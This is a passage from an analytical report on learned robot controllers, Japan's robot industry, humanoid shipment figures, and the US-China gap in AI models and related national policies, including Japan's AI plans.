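The error is lowest at x = 0, so the best prediction sends the hand straight into the cup.

One solution is to divide the possible movements into numbered steps and have the network give each step a probability, as a language model does for the next word. Left and right each get about 50 percent, the middle gets almost nothing, and the program picks a side. Google's RT-2 model of 2023 worked this way, with 256 steps for each direction of movement. Another solution, called diffusion policy, starts with a random movement and corrects it repeatedly until it resembles one of the demonstrated paths. Columbia University, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute developed it the same year. Toyota's institute is in the United States, where Japanese electronics companies had also put much of their software research.

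The network usually plans about a second of movement, takes in new images and plans again. Servo control still carries out the movement, as it did in the 1980s, so a learned controller depends on good motors and gears.

### Why robot data are scarce

Language models could learn from text already on the web, but robots had no comparable store of data, because nobody had recorded the joint angles and forces involved in tasks such as washing dishes. The American start-up Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of robot data for its first general model in 2024. That was a lot for robotics, but less than the time one person spends awake in two years.

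Video from the web offers much more variety, but it does not record how hard a hand is gripping, and a human hand moves differently from a two-fingered gripper. Simulation supplies exact positions and forces, and a developer can run thousands of simulated robots at once. It has worked well for walking but is less reliable for cables, cloth and tightly fitting parts, where small errors in simulated friction or stiffness can change the result. Developers therefore combine all three sources.

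Demonstrations are slow to collect, though a large company can afford the wages. If 100 operators each recorded eight hours a day, 250 days a year, they would produce 200,000 hours. At 2,000 yen an hour, their wages would total 400 million yen. The robots, computing and supervision would cost more. The company would also have to find enough different objects, rooms and tasks, because repeated recordings of the same task with the same object would add very little.

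Factory robots have the same problem on a larger scale. For example, an arm that runs a 30-second program for 2,000 hours a year, with a new program each month, would complete 240,000 cycles, but its twelve programs would contain only six minutes of different movements. Most of these arms also have no camera recording what they handle, and a network cannot learn to respond to images from joint angles alone.

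A factory owner could make the data more useful by adding cameras and force sensors, matching their recordings to the robot's movements and labelling each task. The best things to record are jobs that vary, such as bin picking or plugging in loose cables, and the moments when a worker has to correct the robot. The robot's maker would also need permission to use the recordings, which owners have strong reasons to refuse. Japan's 450,000 installed robots are therefore better seen as places where companies could collect data than as an existing store of it.

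### What learned robots could do by late 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model on 10 November. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers. A separate model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96 percent.

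This job was difficult for older robots because loose brackets lie in a different position every time. At a 96 percent success rate, a robot on a line that needs 60 brackets an hour would fail about once every 25 minutes. That may be acceptable if the robot detects the failure and tries again, but not if someone has to stop the line. In the 1960s, Hitachi gave up its first vision system for transistors, which had a success rate of about 95 percent. Google has not published the number of attempts or the robot's speed, so it is hard to compare the robot's cost with that of a human worker.

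Performance also varies greatly between tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives these success rates for the previous version on Apollo:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Pick things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Pick things up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
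| Use a dustpan | 32% |

Screwing in a bulb is probably harder than unscrewing one because the robot has to line up the threads first. The newer model raised success rates by 30 to 100 percent over an earlier baseline, depending on the kind of task, and worked 20 to 30 percent faster. Doubling a 36 percent success rate would bring it to 72 percent, which is a big improvement, but the robot would still fail more than one time in four.

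General language models can also control robots, but how well they do so depends largely on how they are connected to the robot. Anthropic found that they mostly failed when they drove the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. Newer models were substantially better at adjusting their strategies and at turning images into suitable actions. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on an MIT website, adds that such models take a long time to think between commands, and that established robot systems may be more reliable where safety matters.

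Google, Anthropic and Apptronik are all American. The most visible results in robot learning have come from much the same companies as the best language models, with Apptronik, a start-up, supplying the robot hardware.

### Humanoid shipments

China produces far more humanoid robots than any other country. Two market research firms separately counted shipments for the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research published its count in *global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent yoy in h1 2026* (2026), and TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports the count by Smart Analytics Global.

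| | Counterpoint Research | Smart Analytics Global |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | over 22,000 | about 19,100 |
| AGIBOT (China) | about 9,700 | about 8,400 |
| Unitree (China) | over 7,000 | about 5,900 |
| Forecast for the whole of 2026 | over 50,000 | nearly 60,000 |

The five largest vendors in Counterpoint Research's count are all Chinese and shipped 86 percent of the total, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot* (2026). Smart Analytics Global puts the share of all Chinese vendors at more than 97 percent, with the rest of the world shipping fewer than 600 humanoids in six months. Neither firm's published summary lists Japan separately, but Japan's shipments must be part of that remainder. Honda, whose P2 and Asimo once led the field, retired Asimo in 2022.

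Chinese customers also bought more than 85 percent of the humanoids, so China's lead depends mainly on domestic sales. The totals are less certain than the ranking. *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) cites the research firm Omdia's figure of roughly 13,000 for 2025, while Counterpoint Research's growth forecast implies about 16,000.

The two firms disagree about what the robots do. Counterpoint Research finds that over 60 percent went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, 19 percent to service and guidance, 13 percent to manufacturing and 5 percent to logistics. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 percent. Counterpoint Research's figures for service and guidance, manufacturing, and logistics total only 37 percent, so the firms probably classify some uses differently. Dancing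 robots that a company rents out, for example, could count as either entertainment or commercial use.

Counterpoint Research's more detailed breakdown implies that about 2,900 humanoids went into manufacturing in six months. Factories worldwide install more than half a million ordinary industrial robots a year. Even in China, humanoids are still a tiny addition to factory automation, although AGIBOT has put groups of them on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts.

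### Japan's robot makers and their partners

Japan is much stronger in robot parts than in finished humanoids. Harmonic Drive Systems and Nabtesco are leading makers of the precision gears in robot joints, and Fanuc and Yaskawa make motors and controllers as well as complete arms. These companies can sell to almost anyone whose robots need to be accurate and last for years. Their advantage is smaller in humanoids, where Unitree, for one, designs its own motors and gears and competes on price.

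Fanuc and Yaskawa have turned to foreign companies for much of the computing. In 2023 Yaskawa launched Motoman Next, a line of robots meant to adapt to their surroundings, with a built-in Nvidia computer. In December 2025 Fanuc announced that it would work with Nvidia on physical AI. It also released software that connects its robots to ROS 2, an open-source system used by many robotics researchers, which makes it easier for outside developers to control a Fanuc arm with a neural network.

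This is a considerable change for a company that used to keep customers within its own control system. It makes Fanuc's arms more attractive to AI developers, who can now test a model on them without first learning a proprietary language. Those developers can also move the same model to a competitor's arm more easily later.

Telexistence, a Tokyo start-up, already has a way to collect varied data. Its robots restock drinks in FamilyMart convenience stores in Japan, and remote operators in the Philippines take over when a robot gets into difficulty. These interventions produce data on how a person recovers from a dropped bottle or a badly placed can, which a robot repeating the same weld does not provide. In 2025 Telexistence began working with Physical Intelligence, an American company that is training the model, to make its robots more autonomous.

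### Shared data and public money

The AI Robot Association (AIRoA), founded in December 2024, is Japan's main attempt to pool robot data. Its chair is Tetsuya Ogata, a robot-learning researcher at Waseda University. The association wants companies to share the cost of collecting data and plans to publish data and models that anyone can build on.

AIRoA's first public dataset, released in 2025, contains about 94 hours of demonstrations in 25,469 recordings, which average 13 seconds each. Operators made them with Toyota's Human Support Robot, a wheeled machine with one arm. The recordings include camera images and the forces at the robot's wrist, and labels divide longer tasks into smaller steps. The dataset is carefully made, but it is less than 1 percent of the size of what Physical Intelligence had used a year earlier.

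Through the research agency NEDO, METI has committed about 20 billion yen to a much larger effort, a data platform for robot foundation models that AIRoA is building. At the wages in the earlier example, that sum could pay for millions of hours of demonstrations, so money should not limit the dataset's size. Persuading members to contribute their most useful data will be harder. Earlier consortia seemed to work less well when members sold competing products, and a robot maker has little reason to give competitors recordings of its customers' most difficult jobs. AIRoA can avoid some of this conflict by collecting its own data in homes, shops and laboratories.

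One goal of the government's longer-term Moonshot programme is to develop robots by 2050 that learn on their own and work alongside people. The best-known result so far is AIREC, a caregiving humanoid from a Waseda University team led by Shigeki Sugano. It weighs about 150 kilograms and can practise tasks such as rolling a person onto their side. In early 2025 Sugano expected it to be ready for care homes and hospitals around 2030, at a price of at least 10 million yen. Turning a frail person safely requires excellent control of force, which suits Japan's engineering skills. But AIREC's price would be well above that of most current humanoids. Smart Analytics Global's forecasts of humanoid revenue and shipments for 2026 imply an average price of about $27,000, or roughly 4 million yen.

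### SoftBank's purchase of ABB's robot business

In October 2025 SoftBank agreed to pay $5.375 billion for the robot business of ABB, a Swiss company and one of the largest makers of industrial robots. SoftBank is also a major investor in OpenAI, a leading AI developer, so the purchase would have put OpenAI and the robot business under partly shared ownership.

EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank's Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026) reports that SoftBank received notice on 4 November 2026 that China's foreign investment review office had prohibited it from buying ABB's robotics business in China. The European Commission had already approved the deal, according to Inside IT's *China blockiert ABB-Deal mit Softbank* (2026). EconoTimes' *ABB and SoftBank Weigh China Carve-Out After Robotics Deal Ban* (2026) reports that by 10 November the sale was still incomplete, and the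 two companies were considering separating the Chinese operations so that the rest of it could go ahead.

Without China, SoftBank would get a much weaker business. China is ABB's largest market for robots, and ABB makes more than 90 percent of the robots for its Chinese customers there. Inside IT, citing the Financial Times, reports that the reason for the ban was officials' fear that robotics data would leave the country and help train foreign AI models, possibly including OpenAI's. This suggests that a Japanese company with robots in Chinese factories cannot count on taking the data back to Japan. The officials' concern does not prove that the data would be useful for training, since most factory movements are so repetitive.

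### Who would earn the money

Japan could make a comeback without building the best model. According to The Robot Report, one version of Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a completely new robot with a few hours of data. If several companies sell models like that, Fanuc could let customers choose one and earn its money from arms that stay accurate for years, spare parts and servicing. Knowledge of production lines would also become more valuable, because someone would still have to decide which jobs a robot running such a model should do and what happens when it fails. Japan's ageing population gives companies a strong reason to try these robots there.

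Easy adaptation can also work against robot makers. If a model needs only a few hours to adapt to a new robot, a customer can replace a Japanese arm with a cheaper one almost as easily as it can replace the model. Whichever group has fewer good competitors, robot makers or model developers, will be able to charge more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page describes the product as "the intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". If it became that, robot makers would be in much the same position as the personal computer makers that bought their operating systems from Microsoft and their processors from Intel. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the system can coordinate several machines at once. A factory might therefore choose the model first and the robots afterwards.

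Better models may also reduce the need for expensive hardware. The roboticist interviewed by Scientific American had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone, after more demonstrations. That threatens Japan's advantage in precise sensors and joints. But a robot opening a door with a key can work slowly and correct its mistakes. A robot that fits parts together every few seconds has less time for corrections, so accurate joints should keep more of their value in factories.

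Chinese producers have a different advantage. They can sell robots cheaply, put them to work in a huge home market and use what they learn there to improve the next version. Counterpoint Research describes unmanned pharmacies and other shops as important places to gather training data, and some of Leju Robotics' humanoids work in centres set up to produce such data. China could therefore gain in both robots and machine-learning models.

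The weak point in this argument is the quality of the experience, since a humanoid that repeats a dance produces little new information, just like an arm that repeats a weld. Exports may also be difficult. According to TechRepublic, recent American rules generally deny new foreign-made advanced robots the approval they need for import or sale, although conditional approvals are possible. The rules it describes are not limited to China, so they could also hinder Japanese makers that don't build their robots in the United States.

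At the end of 2026, American companies appear to lead in models and Chinese companies in humanoids. Japan's best prospects are in components and in industrial arms that run other companies' models. That could be a good business, but it would repeat the division of labour that Fanuc's chief executive proposed to General Motors in 1982, in which Japan would make the machines and the Americans would supply the software.

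### Results to look for by 2030

The following results would help to decide between the three outcomes. The thresholds are judgements. The one-third threshold is roughly Japan's present share of all robot production, so if Japan kept that share among robots with learned controllers, its old lead would have carried over.

| Measure in 2030 | Japanese comeback | Value goes to model makers | Value goes to Chinese producers |
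|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of robots with learned controllers | Japanese makers have at least a third by value | Several countries' makers share the market at falling prices | Chinese makers have more than half outside China as well |
| Models on new Japanese robots | Japanese models, or several foreign ones that customers can exchange | One or two American models on most of them | Chinese models on many of them |
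| Profits | Makers of arms and gears keep or raise their margins | Fees for models take a growing part of what customers pay | Chinese makers stay profitable despite low prices |
| Humanoid shipments | Japanese makers have at least 10 percent | Makers from many countries use the same few models | Chinese makers still have over 80 percent |

Shipments should be the easiest of these to check. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 humanoids by 2030, and Smart Analytics Global forecasts about 500,000. A Japanese share of one tenth would be about 50,000 humanoids a year. If the world total is still below 100,000, humanoid shipments will be weak evidence of who has won, and the spread of learned controllers on ordinary arms will be better evidence.

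Profits will be harder to measure, because large companies rarely publish separate figures for robot models. A robot's nationality may also be unclear. If SoftBank completes its purchase, an ABB robot built in Europe and running an OpenAI model would be the product of a Japanese group. Its success would count as Japanese for SoftBank's shareholders, but it would not show that Japan's factories or engineers had gained an advantage in machine learning.

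## What the case implies for today's AI leads and national strategies

American companies have the strongest AI models today, much as Japanese factories had the most robots in the 1980s. Japan's experience gives some idea of how long such a lead can last and which policies might help other countries catch up.

### Three ways to lead

Being the best at one method, staying ahead when the method changes, and using a technology more widely than rivals are separate achievements, and a country that manages one may not manage the others. Japan led in programmed robot arms for about thirty years, but that lead did not carry over to machine learning, and Japanese service companies were slow to benefit from computers.

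The United States, by contrast, lost its early lead in robots but stayed ahead in AI when neural networks replaced hand-written rules, even though its government had also bet heavily on symbolic AI. American skill with expert systems helped little after 2012, when the money and data of the country's internet companies mattered more.

Developers build today's leading models by training large neural networks on huge collections of text, then on tasks with checkable answers. If researchers found a method that needed far less computing, American data centres would lose part of their value, as ICOT's logic machines did when ordinary processors improved. The loss would probably be smaller this time, because AI chips can do many kinds of arithmetic, whereas ICOT designed its machines for one style of programming.

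### The gap between American and Chinese models

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months.

Tests from 2026 give similar results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April. DeepSeek itself estimated the gap at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates about equal to a model that OpenAI had released six months earlier.

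By October the gap looked much smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were about 3 percent behind, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. But a small percentage can hide a large difference in ability. The table gives some of CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

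| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Fixing faults in published software | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Exploiting flaws in browser software | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 averaged about 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on the first two tests and about 28 points behind on the last two. The first two tests were easy for all three models, so there was little room for a gap. CAISI also keeps the program-rewriting test private, which prevents developers from training on its questions.

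The same contrast appeared with Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI. It ranked third in the world for general ability in July, according to the Associated Press' *China closes the technology gap with the U.S* (2026). But British and American government testers found it significantly worse at cyber tasks than the best American models (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI, 2026).

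Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November, after the estimate of a 3 percent gap. Late that month, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that China could be up to nine months behind. Most of the evidence fits a gap of six to nine months on difficult work better than a gap of 3 percent.

### Open models and falling costs

Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind.

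Open models make a lead harder to turn into profit. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Moonshot priced Kimi K3 well below the American models it competed with. In early October a DeepSeek model was the most used on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models. OpenRouter's figures leave out most people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they reflect some developers' preferences rather than each model's total number of users.

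Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 in computing today would cost $77 next year and $6 the year after. The rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates from 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

The 13-fold figure is for the cost of using a model at a fixed level of performance, and does not show that building the next leading model is getting cheaper. Followers can soon afford what the leader can do today, but by then the leader may have a better model.

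### Compute, capital and faster research

Staying among the leaders in AI has become much more expensive. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In 2025, it spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

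American export controls add to the difference by keeping the most advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, out of China. The consultant Paul Triolo told Egypt Independent that Chinese developers cannot get enough chips from domestic suppliers either, because the controls also limit how many those suppliers can make.

A second problem for Chinese chipmakers is that their chips often use different software systems, so developers have to adapt their models to each one. Japan's computer makers had a similar problem in the 1960s.

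Some people in the Chinese AI industry expected the American lead to last. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who ran Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20 percent. He made this estimate before the strong Chinese releases of that summer. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* also reports that American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger than China's.

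The United States has a much larger lead over China in private AI investment than in measured model performance. American AI companies raised 23 times as much private capital as Chinese ones in 2025, but the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese model in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The performance gap may be small partly because the tests are easy, and the investment comparison omits Chinese state funds. Followers can also save money by using published research and by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

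AI could make a lead last longer by speeding up AI research. Suppose the leader's models double the speed of its research, while a follower's older models raise its speed by half. Each year, the leader would do what used to take two years and the follower what used to take 18 months, so the follower would fall behind by another six months of work at the old pace. The follower could narrow this difference by buying access to the leader's models or using slightly older open ones. AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code, but coding is only part of research, and it is unclear how much faster research as a whole has become.

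### Where the comparison with Japan fails

A better welding robot did not help with translation or accounting, but one language model can help with both and also write software. A lead in AI therefore gives a country an advantage in many more industries than a lead in robots did.

Today's AI may also help build its successor. Fanuc used robots to assemble other robots, which made production cheaper, but people still had to design each new model. In the review by Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might replace workers so quickly that its self-replication drives its spread. Ding blames the slow spread of computers in Japan on a shortage of trained people. Such a shortage would matter much less if AI drove its own spread.

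The generality of language models may also let customers leave an AI leader faster than they left Japanese robot makers. A factory that changes its brand of robot has to reprogram and test its production line, but a company can often send the same written instructions to a different language model within hours.

China is also a much larger rival than Japan was. Kang points out that China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of the American output per person to match the size of the American economy. Ding replies that China's economy is still only about 65 percent the size of America's, slightly below the share he gives for Japan in the 1990s.

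### What Ding's theory predicts

Ding expects the United States to spread AI through its economy more successfully than China, because it is better placed to train large numbers of engineers who can apply the technology. He thinks American policymakers worry too much about inventions leaking to China and warns them against turning away Chinese students, who add to the American supply of AI engineers.

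Recent figures make that forecast less certain. Undergraduate enrolment in American computing programmes fell by more than 12 percent in fall 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, and graduate enrolment has fallen by 27 percent in two years. The Next Web also reports that migration of AI specialists to the United States has dropped by 89 percent.

The fall in computing enrolment is not a clear warning, because companies may no longer need as many programmers. Students may be responding to a shortage of entry-level jobs now that AI can write much of the code, and people trained in other subjects can use AI to write their own programs. Fewer computing graduates could then support the same amount of AI adoption. The effect on the workforce will take several years to appear.

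Chinese policy is close to what Ding's theory supports. According to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, American laboratories have concentrated on expensive leading models, while China has emphasised open models and rapid use in industry. The commission's *Two Loops* (2026) attributes this partly to China's shortage of advanced chips. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that China's "AI Plus" programme aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government. The United States could therefore fall behind in the use of AI even if it keeps its lead in models.

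### Japan's AI law and plans since 2025

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. It is the country's first law specifically about AI, and it sets out general principles with no monetary penalties, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. The act also provides for a national AI plan and a Strategic Headquarters to coordinate the ministries (*Act on Promotion of Research and Development...*, Japanese Law Translation, 2025).

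The cabinet adopted the first *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2025) on 23 December 2025, warning that Japan was behind even some smaller economies in developing AI and that the gap was growing every year (Jiji Press, *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI*, 2025). The government issued *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) about seven months later, citing the rapid spread of AI agents, which plan and carry out whole tasks. It acknowledged that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind growing countries in both AI use and private investment.

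The second plan concentrates on "vertical AI" and "physical AI". Vertical AI means systems for a particular field, such as shipbuilding or medical care, that use the records and unwritten know-how of its workplaces. Physical AI includes robots and self-driving vehicles. The government expects Japan's workplace data and hardware to give the country an advantage in both. Hardware is a more plausible source of advantage than data from factory robots, because most of that data is repetitive and private.

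The plan cites projections for combined public and private investment by fiscal 2040: 23.1 trillion yen for vertical AI, 10.5 trillion for physical AI and 68 trillion for semiconductors. These sums depend largely on what companies decide to spend, so they are not a government budget. The government also expects faster adoption of AI to raise yearly productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points, which would make the economy about 2 percent more productive after ten years.

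Direct support for Japanese models began before the law. In 2024, METI and the research agency NEDO started GENIAC, a programme that pays part of developers' computing costs. A subsidiary of Preferred Networks used this support to train a PLaMo model with 100 billion weights. For fiscal 2026, METI budgeted about 387 billion yen, roughly what Anthropic spends on computing in three weeks, for domestic models, data infrastructure and physical AI.

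The results so far are modest. Japanese models can do well on local subjects, as a later version of PLaMo did on Japan's securities exam, but none competes with the best American or Chinese models in general ability. The government has moved faster in using AI, introducing an internal service called GENAI for about 180,000 public employees. That number does not measure how often they use it or how much time it saves.

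### Backing one architecture

The Fifth Generation project is fairly strong evidence against tying a long programme to one kind of computer, since ordinary processors soon caught up with ICOT's machines. It is much less clear that MITI should have backed neural networks instead, because its Real World Computing programme did not produce a lead either.

A government can reduce the risk by supporting several approaches and making later funding depend on earlier results, as Haridi and Sundstrom recommended. Japan's current plan follows part of this advice. It favours certain uses of AI but does not prescribe one technical design, and it calls for the ability to manage several models at once.

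### Consortia and skills

Research consortia have the best statistical support of any policy Japan tried, but the measured gains were small. Consortia make more sense for early research than for pooling commercial data, which competing members have reason to withhold.

There is strong evidence that new courses are not enough if employers have few jobs to offer, as the fall in graduate recruitment after 2008 showed. Public money is better justified for researchers, who take many years to train. Canada's support for neural networks is encouraging, but it is only one case.

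Japan's plan promises better conditions for leading researchers and support that continues in stages. Such policies can be hard to sustain. Ding notes that many people share the benefits of spreading a technology, while a subsidy for one industry benefits a smaller group that can campaign for it more easily.

### Data law and public computing

Japan's permissive copyright law may have helped AI developers, but it was not enough to produce leading models. A 2026 amendment to the privacy law goes further and will let companies share personal data without each person's consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or other work that counts as compiling statistics. There will be penalties for breaking these conditions. A chain of shops could give its customers' purchase records to an AI developer, but the law does not require such transfers. The shops, like factory owners with their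 robot data, may still prefer to keep the records from competitors.

The Japanese record offers the least guidance on public computing. A lack of machines was not the main obstacle for ATR's researchers in the 1980s or the Tokyo team of 2012, but leading models now need far more computing. Anthropic spends more on computing in two weeks than the Fifth Generation project cost in eleven years, even after generously adjusting for inflation.

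No university computer will match that, but a shared one can let researchers test new methods on a smaller scale. Japan plans to expand shared computing and build a successor to its Fugaku supercomputer. ICOT's experience suggests these machines should run the software researchers elsewhere already use, so that researchers in Japan and abroad can use each other's results.

### Home-grown models

Governments may pay for domestic models to build companies that can lead the world, or to protect themselves against losing access to foreign systems. Japan's plan combines these aims under the name "AI sovereignty", which includes avoiding excessive dependence on any one country or company.

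Japan's record gives little reason to hope for world leadership in AI. NEC's computers designed for Japanese writing had few buyers abroad, and the Japanese deep learning framework Chainer lost to one with more users. A model built mainly around Japanese language and customs could also attract few users abroad.

The case for protection is stronger, although it rests on security rather than the history of Japanese industry. A government needs a model good enough for essential work, though not necessarily the best in the world, as well as people who can maintain it and computers to run it on. Open-weight models make this cheaper, since nobody can withdraw a copy that a ministry already has. The government can also help as a customer, as the post office did with address-reading machines.

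South Korea has chosen a more competitive approach. In August 2025 its science ministry selected five teams to build large models, offered them chips and data, and planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained. In January 2026 it dropped two teams, including one led by Naver. The ministry can therefore change direction much sooner than ICOT could under its ten-year plan. However, frequent contests may discourage teams from trying ideas that take years to work. South Korea had five notable models in 2025, but the selected teams had only a few months to work that year, so those models do not show that the policy succeeded.

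### Fear of rivals

Foreign governments greatly overestimated the Fifth Generation. They reacted to a plan and forecasts before ICOT had built a machine. Governments can now examine what a rival has made. CAISI, for example, downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, so concern about Chinese AI has a better factual basis than the alarm about Japan did in 1982.

Exaggeration is still possible, because the same models can look 3 percent or eight months behind, depending on the measure. People who raise the alarm may also benefit from it, as some did in the 1980s. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that American AI companies were lobbying against open-weight models because they saw those models as serious competition.

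Defenders of the 1980s programmes can argue that the research was useful even if the fear of Japan was misplaced. Strategic Computing paid for work on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, where a neural network was steering a van by 1989. The European programmes created lasting links between companies and universities. These results are a good reason not to call the money wasted, but they are a weaker argument for racing, since governments could have funded the same research without believing that Japan was about to dominate computing.

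A mistaken race could also do more harm now. The programmes of the 1980s mainly risked public money, whereas companies in a hurry today may release powerful models without adequate safeguards. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building attacks on software, the model refused none of them. A hasty release could put a model with this weakness into public hands, although the result does not show that competition caused the weakness.

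Some people want American AI companies to slow down and leave more time for safety work. In the LessWrong essay *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how a slowdown would change the gap between American and Chinese models. The answer depends on where Chinese progress comes from. If it comes mainly from China's own chips, researchers and data, Chinese developers would soon catch up. If much of it comes from distilling American models or from smuggled chips, an American slowdown would slow China too, and American companies could protect their lead by making distillation harder. An average lag of seven months doesn't show how the gap would change, because it measures the gap while both countries are moving as fast as they can.
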